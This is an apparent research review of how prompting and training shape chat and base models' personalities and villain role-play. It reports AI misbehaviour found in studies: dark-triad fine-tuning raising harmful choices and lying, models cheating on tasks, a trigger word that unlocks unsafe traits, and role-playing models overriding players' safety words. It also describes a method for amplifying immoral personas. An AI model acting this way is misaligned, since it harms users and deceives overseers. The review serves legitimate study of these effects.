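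These ranges are at least as wide as those from questionnaires. On the Big Five alone, Llama 2 7B Chat covered about 44 percent of the TRAIT scale and GPT-3.5 about 70 percent. Serapio-García and colleagues found questionnaire ranges of 39 and 62 percent of the maximum for models of the same names. The difference is much larger for Mistral 7B Instruct, which covered 66 percent on TRAIT and 20 percent on the questionnaires. The prompts differed, and TRAIT's scoring widens ranges because it counts a slight preference for a high option as much as a strong one. Still, these results give no sign that ranges shrink when the questions aren't about the model itself.

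Under persona prompts, the dark traits were much more strongly correlated than they are in people. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.25 in people, and narcissism and psychopathy at 0.95, compared with 0.50. Lee and colleagues suspect that extreme prompts inflate these figures, which is likely. Even so, a model may portray the same kind of bad character for every dark trait, although it can score near 100 on each.

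### Why some profiles are harder to produce

The success score was 79.8 for high psychopathy and 72.3 for high neuroticism, compared with 87.3 for high Machiavellianism and 85.4 for high narcissism. The abstract also lists low conscientiousness as hard to elicit. When told to be low in conscientiousness, the four models still chose the conscientious option in 29.6 percent of scenarios on average, which gives a success score of 70.4, the lowest of all 16 profiles.

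Lee and colleagues conjecture that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that developers train models to avoid, and that this training stops prompts from bringing it out. The other profiles don't fit this explanation very well. Low openness, which means little more than preferring the familiar, had a success score of about 78, slightly below high psychopathy. Low agreeableness, which is much closer to harmful behaviour, scored about 87.

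The psychopathy result also depends a lot on wording. GPT-4 scored 37.3, 80.0 and 99.7 with the three versions of the prompt. The inducible range concerns what prompting can produce, so the best wording is a better guide to it than the average. With the best wording for each model, all four scored above 90. Low conscientiousness was still hard to induce in Llama 2 7B Chat, which chose the conscientious option in at least 32 percent of scenarios with every wording.

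Limited ability to follow instructions explains at least part of the difficulty. GPT-4 scored only 0.3 on psychopathy by default, yet it had the highest overall success. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest, and some of its failures had nothing to do with avoiding harm. With one wording, a prompt for *low* Machiavellianism raised its Machiavellianism score from 28.1 to 48.8. The trait's description seems to have affected its answers more than the instruction to be low in it. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models had become better at adopting assigned roles, and credited both better training data and better alignment techniques. If alignment mainly added resistance, models should have become worse at this.

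The best evidence for the conjecture is a comparison of two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. The 13B model followed most personas better than the 7B model. For example, the conscientiousness score under the low prompt fell from 46.7 in the 7B model to 30.2 in the 13B model. But the psychopathy score under the high prompt fell from 72.0 to 61.7, when better instruction following should have raised it, so something specific to psychopathy may be keeping the score down. One pair of models can't settle this, especially when wording matters so much.

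Lee and colleagues did not run a control that gave a base model a dark persona. If high psychopathy were also harder to elicit from a base model than high narcissism, post-training could not be the whole explanation. Pretraining text might contain fewer convincing psychopaths, or the psychopathic options in TRAIT might be cruder and therefore less probable as answers. Tice and colleagues had suitable pairs of base and chat models but asked them to answer only as an AI or with no role.

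The control should be feasible. To study evil characters in base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described in the third person a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, added a situation beginning "If Alex", and let the model continue the text. A TRAIT scenario could take the same form, ending with the options and the start of Alex's choice. The base model would first have to pass a check on harmless traits, because near-random answers would look like moderate psychopathy.

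### Newer chat models asked to look bad

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave the dark-triad part of TRAIT to seven more recent chat models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3. By default, most scored close to zero on psychopathy and higher on Machiavellianism. The researchers then described situations in which looking good or bad might be useful, without telling the models how to answer. In one, the model was a candidate for a senior job that involved making decisions harmful to employees. This scenario raised Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in most models but had mixed effects on psychopathy.

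Explicit instructions had a much stronger effect. When Popa and colleagues told the models to appear ruthless and strategic to get the job, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 points in most of them. Psychopathy also rose a lot in several models, but less consistently. This is weak evidence that models resist psychopathy in particular, because "ruthless" and "strategic" describe Machiavellianism better than the impulsive thrill-seeking of psychopathy. In a second version, a defendant had to appear severely impaired to get treatment instead of punishment. This raised the scores less, but severe impairment doesn't describe psychopathy either.

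Some models resisted by not answering. Most models skipped fewer than 3 percent of the scenarios under explicit instructions, but GPT-4.1 left between 37.4 and 61.1 percent unanswered or filtered, particularly in the courtroom version. The answers it did give showed some of the largest increases. Scores based only on answered scenarios can hide this resistance. If a model skips 60 percent of the scenarios and picks the dark option in 90 percent of the rest, it scores 90 but gave a dark answer in only 36 percent of all scenarios. Lee and colleagues' scoring can't record refusals.

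*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in a model that had learned to associate an invented word with unsafe behaviour. The model scored low on all three dark traits by default, but when the word was in the system prompt, all three rose to near the top of the scale. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, while extraversion and neuroticism rose. Ordinary persona prompts don't build on such training, so the result is weak evidence of how easily they work. It does show that a model with low default scores can make almost all the dark choices under a different prompt.

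None of these later studies tested a base model with a dark persona, so it is still a conjecture that post-training causes the resistance to psychopathy. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure how convincingly a chat model would write dialogue for a psychopath.

### Training on questionnaire answers

Training on very little data can bring out dark traits. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (March 2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on answers to personality questionnaires. Each example paired a statement with a reply of strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever indicated more of the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements, and a set combining all three traits had about 140.

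The paper calls the original models "base models", but all seven were already post-trained chat models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The study therefore compares chat models before and after further training and does not supply the missing control.

The training raised scores on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data. Machiavellian training raised Machiavellianism from 2.73 to 4.22 on the five-point scale, and psychopathic training raised psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.58. The traits were again hard to separate, as models trained on narcissistic or psychopathic answers still scored highest on Machiavellianism. Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores.

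Lulla and colleagues also tested the models on moral dilemmas and on a game that rewards lying. In one kind of dilemma, the harmful act serves a greater good, and in the other it is wrong by any ordinary standard. The table compares the original models with those trained on all three traits.

| Behaviour | Before training | After dark-triad training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses harm that serves a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |
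| Endorses harm that is wrong by any standard | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Tells a selfish lie | 34% | 48% |

The last two increases might only reflect more random answers. Each question had two options, so a model that chose more randomly would also move towards 50 percent. This is plausible because the researchers report that the training made the models less useful in general and made them overfit to short answers. But randomness can't explain the rise from 49.6 to 71.9 percent. The Machiavellian models also said they took more pleasure in other people's suffering, but they didn't rate themselves as worse at understanding others' feelings. This pattern also occurs in people with dark traits.

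As in the insecure-code experiment, narrow training had broad effects. The difference is that Lulla and colleagues included a system prompt that called the model a research model and told it to simulate personality profiles and show the behaviour associated with them. The broad changes may therefore partly reflect a chat model following an instruction to act out a character it had inferred from its training. Repeating the experiment without that prompt would help separate a change in the model's default character from a role it plays on request.

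## How chat models play hostile characters

To play a ruthless person in conversation, a model has to keep inventing what that person would say, whereas in a multiple-choice scenario it only has to recognize the ruthless option. Chat models can fall short in conversation in several ways, and a single score for the portrayal doesn't show which one occurred.

Suppose a persona prompt describes Marta, a vain and scheming baker who will do anything to win the village fair. A rival asks her opinion of a cake, and Marta notices that it contains salt instead of sugar. These invented replies show four possible outcomes.

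| Outcome | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not play someone who tricks people, but I can help with the recipe." |
| Softened portrayal | "Mine is better, naturally. But you've used salt, you silly thing, so go and bake another." |
| Name without values | "I am Marta, queen of the fair! Your cake contains salt instead of sugar. Here is how to fix it before Saturday." |
| Full adoption | "It's perfect, darling. Don't change a thing." |

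In the softened portrayal, Marta keeps her vanity but loses her scheming. When the model adopts only the name, the usual helpful assistant answers and calls itself Marta. When the model fully adopts the character, Marta doesn't say an unkind word, which makes hostile characters awkward to score. A reply calling the cake disgusting would sound much nastier but portray her poorly, because Marta wants her rival to enter the cake as it is.

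### Fidelity from paragons to villains

In *Too Good to be Bad* (November 2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues tested how well chat models play characters of different moral standing. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Paragons are virtuous and selfless, flawed-but-good characters mean well, egoists put their own interests first, and villains set out to harm others. The researchers gave each model a character profile and a scene, told it to perform as an expert actor, and had it continue the scene.

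Another language model then compared the dialogue with the profile and gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest single severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of flaws when a character speaks more often. If a character speaks six times and the judge finds one flaw of severity 3 and one of severity 2, the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

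| Condition | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Prompt says "You are playing the role of" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| Prompt says "You are the character of" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Seven models without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| The same models with reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

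Mean fidelity fell at every step from paragons to villains, but almost three quarters of the fall came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The models therefore begin to have difficulty when characters are selfish, even if they are not villains. The difficulty is fairly modest on this scale, since the whole gap between paragons and villains is about one extra point of severity per character.

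The pattern held whether the prompt told the model to be the character or to play it. Reasoning before answering didn't help the models play villains either, which suggests they aren't just failing to think about what a villain would do.

Yi and colleagues also read the dialogues and found that models often replaced manipulation and deceit with plain aggression. In the original version of one fantasy scene, the cunning queen Maeve tries to seduce Erawan, a paranoid king, to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, instead had her call him an "arrogant fool" while he threatened and shoved her, and the judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score in the study, wrote a tense exchange of hints and lost 8 points.

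In Claude's version, Marta calls the cake disgusting. That version would score higher on a measure of range based on how hostile the words sound, although it is less faithful to both characters. It is unclear how common the substitution is, because the evidence comes from reading examples rather than counting cases.

### Adopting a name and adopting values

Moral RolePlay scores how well a model plays a character, but a model could write convincing dialogue for a villain and still give advice that reflects its original values. Personascope, a test suite that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, distinguishes playing a character from a change in values. It gives a model with an assigned persona 30 test items, and a judge model classifies the responses.

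One score, which I'll call depth, measures whether the model introduces itself as the character, denies being an AI and stays in the role when told to drop it. The other, value drift, mainly measures how much more harmful its answers to moral questions and harmful requests become. Both run from 0 to 1. The personas were Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and, as a harmless control, Marie Curie.

With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude usually answered the identity questions as the assistant and seldom refused them outright. It scored 0.43 on identifying itself as Voldemort, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1.

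A model can play a character well and still get a low depth score, because some items ask it to drop any character and say what it really is. A model that answers these items honestly scores lower than one that insists it is Voldemort.

The results for GPT-4.1 show how far the two scores can separate. All the rows below concern Voldemort.

| How the researchers induced the persona | Depth | Value drift |
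|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with the name alone | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also says to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The name alone made the model present itself as Voldemort, but it had much less effect on the model's values. A persona prompt that only names a villain may therefore produce the third outcome in the baking example, and a researcher who only asked "Who are you?" would miss it.

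Thor is a similar persona, which models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute adopted spontaneously after learning to cheat on their tasks. When Berczi and colleagues tested one of these models, it named itself Thor in all 8 samples but soon went back to sounding like an assistant. It refused all 40 harmful requests, even though its system prompt waived ethical constraints.

None of the tested combinations of model, persona and method produced high value drift at low depth, meaning that no model's values changed much unless it also adopted the persona's identity. The scoring partly produces this pattern, because two of the six components of value drift appear to count only responses given in the persona's voice. A model that keeps its usual identity can't score highly on those two.

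The tests also started from named characters, which makes counterexamples harder to find. Training on insecure code can change a model's values without giving it a new name. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared such models with eight toxic role-plays on a questionnaire about moral values. The toxic characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code kept high scores on both while their other moral scores rose, and none of the eight characters had this profile. These self-reports may be weak evidence of behaviour, but they suggest that a model's values can shift without it adopting the persona of a recognizable villain.

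Staying deeper in character isn't always better for the user. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play the antagonist in a game. They told the models to stay menacing and in character but to respect the player's safety signals, including a safety word. A model could therefore fail by never leaving its role or by leaving it too easily. Qwen3 32B overrode the safety signals in 58 percent of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem and broke character in 73 percent. The simulated players were designed to provoke failures, so ordinary players would probably see fewer of them.

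### Why hostile portrayals fall short

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because deceit and selfishness conflict with what developers want from an assistant. Their benchmark can't test this directly, since it compares finished models that differ in many ways. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing successive training stages of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The model played moral and immoral characters in three-character scenes, and GPT-4o scored how faithfully the dialogue reflected their profiles.

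| Training stage | Mostly moral cast | Mostly immoral cast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

The gap after SFT was small enough to be due to chance. DPO then nearly halved fidelity for the immoral casts and slightly raised it for the moral ones, so the model didn't get worse at role-play in general. This makes it more plausible that post-training lowers psychopathy scores on TRAIT, as Lee and colleagues suspect.

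However, DPO isn't the same as safety training, because the chosen answers also share one assistant voice. After DPO, a model may play villains less well because they are harmful or because they sound unlike the assistant. Researchers could separate these explanations by running DPO with and without the safety-related pairs.

Within a character, scores fell most when the profile's goals and moral views were immoral, and fell relatively little when its personality traits were. A chat model's inducible range may therefore include a disagreeable person's manner but not the pursuit of that person's aims. That would help explain how a model can score at the extreme of a Big Five questionnaire and still play a villain poorly.

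Jun and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of morality by rewriting profiles. When they made moral characters immoral, Qwen3 235B's overall role-playing score dropped from 38.06 to 15.89. Rewriting only the characters' motivations lowered it by 12.17 points. But casts that were mostly immoral to begin with scored 29.66, far above the rewritten ones. The rewriting may have produced cruder or less coherent characters, so I wouldn't attribute the whole drop to immorality.

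Weak acting skill is another possible cause. Jun and colleagues tested a way to bring out more of the profile without retraining. At each word, they compared the model's predictions under the full profile with its predictions under a version without the immoral parts, then boosted the words that the full profile made more likely. Fidelity for immoral casts rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3 8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small, so these models evidently had some unused ability to play such characters. Malicious users could, however, exploit more convincing villains.

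Some of the failures in Moral RolePlay look like ordinary weakness at role-play, though. Yi and colleagues calculated an average penalty for each trait, where higher means a worse portrayal. The penalty was 3.54 for deceitful villains, which fits the safety explanation. But it was higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), and developers don't train chat models to avoid loyalty. Perhaps loyalty is hard to portray because it depends on a character's history with particular people, which a short profile can't fully convey.

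The differences between developers are less clear than Yi and colleagues suggest. They single out the Claude models as strongly safety-trained and disproportionately bad at playing villains. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons, but the drop was nearly as large for Grok 4 Fast (0.72) and Qwen3 Max (0.71). Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 0.64 points, close to the middle of the seven models. These figures give little reason to think that Claude's safety training has an unusual effect on its acting.

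Claude stands out in Personascope. Under a system prompt, its personas stayed shallow for all four characters, even the harmless Marie Curie, so training in a particular character seems a better explanation than training against harm. Anthropic trains Claude to have a character of its own, and a model with a firm identity might well resist introducing itself as anyone else.

A shortage of villains in the training text could also make them harder to play. Villains account for only 2.6 percent of the portrayals in the dataset behind Moral RolePlay. But egoists account for 27.5 percent, more than paragons at 23.6 percent, and the largest drop in fidelity came at the step to egoists. If pretraining text has similar proportions, scarcity can't explain the main result.

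A chat model that scores other chat models might mark down an accurate portrayal of a villain because the character is unpleasant. But in Jun and colleagues' study, human raters also scored the moral portrayals higher, by 3.19 to 2.69 for one model and 3.63 to 3.39 for another on a five-point scale. The experiment that boosted immoral content is further evidence that the gap is real, because a judge biased against villains should have lowered its scores. Judge bias may affect the size of the gap, but it probably didn't create it.

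Neither Moral RolePlay nor Personascope tests base models, and Jun and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had already gone through SFT. So we don't yet know whether base models play egoists as well as paragons, or whether they have a scheming character scheme rather than shout. As with psychopathy on TRAIT, if base models showed the same decline, post-training wouldn't be the whole explanation.

A fair test would present each scene as a story to continue. Scenes from famous novels would be a poor choice because the model might reproduce the original text. Jun and colleagues' dataset includes 102 newly invented characters, which would avoid that problem.

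### Whether a prompt can go as deep as fine-tuning

Berczi and colleagues claim that, in models that readily take on personas, a two-sentence system prompt can produce a persona as deep as fine-tuning does. Their evidence is that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for depth when prompted to play Voldemort, compared with 0.72 after plain fine-tuning. It scored between 0.91 and 0.99 with each of four wordings of the instruction to answer in character. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 as the judge changed the depth scores by at most 0.01.

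A reader of their post was sceptical because Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, had found prompted personas much easier to break than trained ones. Maiya and colleagues start with about ten first-person statements describing a character. They use DPO to train the model towards the answers of a larger model playing that character. They then have the model write about itself and talk to itself in character, and train it on those texts with SFT. All 11 characters were variations on an assistant, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

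Maiya and colleagues then added instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role play and answer from its "real identity". A classifier tried to identify the persona from each answer. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models usually kept their character. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its normal voice and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier still recognized the trained personas well, scoring between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1.

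Model size probably contributes to the disagreement, since Maiya and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and larger models follow trait prompts better on questionnaires. But Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found an advantage for fine-tuning even in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that took on Personascope's characters most readily. Their study used historical personas such as Darwin and Aristotle.

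| Method | Answers identity questions as the persona | Worldview score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, plus the prompt | 98.4% | 86.8 |

The prompt alone did as well as fine-tuning on identity but much worse on worldview, which a judge rated from answers to open questions such as what the persona would do as ruler of the world. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models also received the persona's system prompt. It therefore shows that training can add a good deal to a prompt, but not what training achieves alone.

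"Fine-tuning" also covers methods of very different strength. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a period belief into the model's side of a conversation, then replied that many experts disagreed. Llama defended the belief 14.2 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers, and 62.3 percent of the time after character training, the method of Maiya and colleagues. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on what the model internally represents as true, while character training changed it somewhat more. Personascope compared a prompt with ordinary fine-tuning, so its result doesn't contradict the finding that character training is more robust.

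Telling a model to leave its role also tests different things in prompted and character-trained models. A prompted model that returns to being the assistant is obeying the most recent instruction, whereas a character-trained model has no other assistant to return to because training changed the assistant itself. GPT-4.1 was prompted to answer every later question as Voldemort, which may be why it resisted similar requests to leave the role. Its high depth score could therefore reflect strict obedience to the system prompt as much as a deep change in character.

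I think Berczi and colleagues are right that a short prompt can produce a very complete portrayal in some models, so prompting is good enough for measuring which profiles a model can reach. A prompted portrayal is weaker evidence that the profile will persist under pressure, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that assigned personas tend to fade over long conversations.

Trained characters can also weaken outside ordinary chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post from May 2026, tested ten of Maiya and colleagues' personas. The classifier recognized them with scores of 0.86 to 0.94 in chat replies, but only 0.29 to 0.55 in emails the same models wrote while carrying out tasks with software tools. Guessing would score about 0.09, so the emails still showed some of the character. A commenter suggested that the models might simply suppress their personality when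 writing emails, which would be reasonable behaviour for an assistant. The experiment had no prompted personas, so it doesn't show whether a system prompt would have carried over better.

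## Base and chat models simulating real speakers

Recorded conversations are a good test of simulation because they show what a real person said next. Researchers can give a model the start of a conversation and compare the next line it writes with the real one. Kang and colleagues ran this test on matched base and chat models. Their results are strong evidence that base models reproduce human variety better than chat models do, although they never asked a model to take on a particular personality.

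### Predicting a person's next line

The conversations came from five collections. Reddit threads are open discussions between people. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain people's chats with AI assistants, and for these the models wrote the human's side. In MultiWOZ and DialOp, two people work on a task, such as booking a restaurant or planning a trip. Kang and colleagues used 1,024 contexts from each of the first three collections, 807 from MultiWOZ and 306 from DialOp, and every model wrote eight continuations per context. They name seven model pairs but give results for six, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

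One measure was perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is under a model. It equals e raised to the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is a token's probability, so if every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. If a model writes the way people do, human text and its own text should have about the same perplexity. The table shows four of the pairs on Reddit.

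| Model pair | Base, human text | Base, own text | Chat, human text | Chat, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Base models gave human text a higher probability than their chat versions did in all six pairs and all five collections. The difference varied a lot. Post-training lowered the typical probability that Qwen 3 14B gave a token of human text from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 86, but hardly changed it for Mistral Small.

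Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity, which slightly overstates the result. In every row of the table, the base model's own text has a higher perplexity than the human text, and on WildChat it is about 2.5 times as high for two models. This may be because one odd word in a sampled line makes the words after it odd too.

They interpret the results as showing that a few lines of someone's speech can make a base model simulate that speaker. But the models might instead have picked up the topic and tone of the thread. The study doesn't include a control that replaces the person's earlier comments with someone else's to check whether the real next comment becomes less probable.

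### Overlap and variety

Kang and colleagues also compared whole sets of lines using MAUVE. An embedding model turns each line into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups similar lines into clusters, and MAUVE compares how the human and model lines are distributed over the clusters. A score near 1 means the two sets are almost indistinguishable. The score falls if a model leaves out kinds of lines that people write or produces lines that people rarely write.

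The Vendi score measures variety by estimating how many distinct continuations there are among the eight. It is 1 if they all mean the same thing and 8 if they have nothing in common. The table averages both scores over the six pairs.

| Collection | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat | Vendi, base | Vendi, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96 | 0.72 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| WildChat | 0.95 | 0.68 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
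| LMSYS-Chat | 0.93 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.68 | 0.60 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| DialOp | 0.55 | 0.28 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

The base model had the higher Vendi score in all 30 comparisons and the higher MAUVE score in 28. Kang and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Peter West and Christopher Potts that found base models better than aligned ones at randomness and creativity, so the pattern isn't limited to dialogue. But the base models were much less convincing in the two task-based collections, where speakers have definite goals.

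Neither score shows whether a line suits its speaker. MAUVE scores the lines without their conversations, so a model could score well by writing believable Reddit comments in the wrong threads. Each context also had only one human reply, so nobody knows how varied eight human replies would have been, and a Vendi score of 6.4 could be too high.

### What speakers do with their turns

Kang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label conversational acts in MultiWOZ, such as asking for things, giving information and saying thanks, and compared how often each occurred in human and model turns. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

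The evidence that base models capture conversational behaviour better than chat models is mixed. For single acts, the average distance from the human pattern was 0.18 for base models and 0.17 for chat models. For sequences of three acts, it was 0.33 for base models and 0.35 for chat models. Both Qwen 2.5 chat models were closer to people than their base versions on both measures. Kang and colleagues conclude that base models do better, but these figures support only a small advantage in sequences, and not for every model.

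A more striking difference appeared in DialOp, where the traveller had a private list of preferences and the other person helped to plan the trip. After a simple greeting, the human and the base model both replied that they were doing fine, while the chat model's reply was already a request for places that were safe from COVID and had outdoor seating. An annotating model counted an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per chat-model turn, compared with about 0.9 per human turn and 0.9 to 1.2 per base-model turn. Chat models also tended to copy the wording of the list, which makes their preferences easier to spot and exaggerates the gap.

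Persona prompts may have the same effect. For instance, a chat model told to play an anxious person might mention the anxiety in every reply, which most anxious people don't do.

### A base model writes and a chat model chooses

Base models occasionally go off topic and can lose track of a speaker's aims in a long conversation, according to Kang and colleagues, who don't measure how often this happens. In one WildChat example, Mistral Small's base version generated a user message asking the assistant, "How can we make you the me?"

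The proposed remedy is a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate lines and a chat model reads the conversation and picks one. The chat model has to return the line word for word, so it can't rewrite the line in its own voice. In one version, the chat model first plans what the speaker wants to achieve in the turn. In a simpler version, it takes the first candidate that meets a list of criteria.

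The table compares Mistral Small's base version alone with a tandem in which Qwen 3 14B chose among its lines.

| Collection | MAUVE, base alone | MAUVE, tandem | Vendi, base alone | Vendi, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

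The tandem lost some variety everywhere but had more than any chat model writing alone, except Mistral Small's chat version on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. It also came closest to the human pattern of conversational acts, with a distance of 0.28 for sequences of three. The large MAUVE gain on MultiWOZ is less certain, because when Qwen 3's base version wrote the candidates instead, the tandem scored 0.40, compared with 0.71 for that base model alone.

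The candidate lines need to come from a base model. When the chat version of Qwen 3 14B both wrote and chose them, the Vendi score on Reddit was only 3.1. The experiment couldn't show whether a tandem keeps track of a speaker's aims for longer, because the models replaced one turn at a time in conversations otherwise written by humans.

### Trait lists and life stories

Kang and colleagues point out that short trait lists fit many different people, and Big Five prompts are short trait lists. Nine levels for each of five traits give 9⁵ = 59,049 profiles. If 8 billion people were spread evenly across these profiles, about 135,000 would share each one.

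To keep a character consistent, Kang and colleagues recommend adding any new trait to the context when it emerges, before asking the next question. This wasn't possible in the reliability check that base models failed, because each questionnaire item came in a fresh prompt.

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used life stories to specify a person in more detail. They asked base models "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers, such as one in the voice of someone in their sixties who had grown up poor in the backwoods. Because a story may not mention the person's age or income, they then asked each character demographic questions several times and estimated the probability of each answer.

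Next, they matched the stories to people who had taken real opinion surveys. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the character has each of the person's traits. If a character has a 0.8 probability of being over 65 and a 0.5 probability of having a degree, the story scores 0.4 for a graduate over 65. They then prompted the model with the best-matching story, and it answered the survey in character, with its earlier answers still in the context.

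The table shows how far the models' answers were from people's on a survey about food and medicine. It uses the Wasserstein distance, so lower is better. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057.

| Description of the person | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, chat | Mixtral 8x22B, base | Mixtral 8x22B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography listing traits | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.260 | 0.532 |
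| Questions and answers about traits | 0.238 | 0.422 | 0.347 | 0.567 |
| Life story | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.472 |

Life stories helped, but using a base model instead of a chat model helped much more. In both families, the base model did far better with a short biography than the chat model did with a life story. The base model does have to be capable enough to have this advantage, because the Llama 3 8B base model scored 0.416 with life stories, about the same as the 70B chat model.

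The advantage of stories over trait lists is also less consistent than Moon and colleagues suggest. On two other surveys, stories beat both kinds of list for Llama, but Mixtral did better with the short biography (0.359 against 0.392 and 0.237 against 0.320). The abstract reports an improvement of up to 18 percent, but that figure corresponds to a comparison between well-matched and randomly matched stories, so it is little evidence that stories work better than lists.

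Later projects made the stories longer and checked them more carefully. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single question with an interview in which all the model's previous answers stay in its context, and used a language model to review the results. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) followed the same procedure and used a critic model to discard weak stories, much as the chat model in a tandem rejects weak lines. *Anamnesis* (2026) packages the method as an open-source survey platform.

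The same approach could give base models a fairer personality test. A researcher could generate many life stories, select those of very disagreeable people, and have the model answer a questionnaire after each one, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. However, Moon and colleagues noticed that Llama 3 8B tended to repeat its previous answer, which made its responses look more consistent than they were. Reversed items would help reveal this repetition.

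Kang and colleagues expect even a good base model to struggle with combinations of traits. Personality affects everyday word choice, so pretraining text contains plenty of evidence about single traits. Text in which the same person shows a trait and also describes themselves is much rarer, and text in which they describe two of their traits is rarer still. Kang and colleagues suggest that this scarcity is why simulated people's traits correlate more strongly than real people's do. If they are right, the problem begins in pretraining, and a base model won't automatically be better at unusual profiles.

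### When a description names the attitude

The case for using chat models is stronger when the prompt says exactly what the character is like. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, using six base models and their chat versions. Each prompt described a persona from one group with a stated attitude to another group of the same kind, such as a gay person who likes, dislikes or feels neutral about straight people. The model then had to give that person's opinion.

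The base models received the start of a sentence to complete. When the chat models received the same text, about two thirds of their answers included remarks made as an AI assistant and about 40 percent contained moralizing. Lyman and colleagues therefore told the chat models to complete the sentence without editorializing or responding as an assistant. The base models' opinions matched the stated attitude in nearly 80 percent of cases. Even with the added instruction, the chat models' opinions matched it about 20 percentage points less often.

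Most of the gap came from personas who disliked the other group. The two kinds of model were much closer when the persona liked the group, and chat models did slightly better when the persona was neutral. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9 percent of the chat models'. When asked about cargo shorts, which were unrelated to the persona's group, chat models were slightly more likely than base models to give an opinion that fitted the prompt.

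Chat models don't always follow an explicit description better than base models do. They can fail to follow one if the attitude it describes is unpleasant, and a base model can follow one well if it is written as an unfinished first-person sentence.

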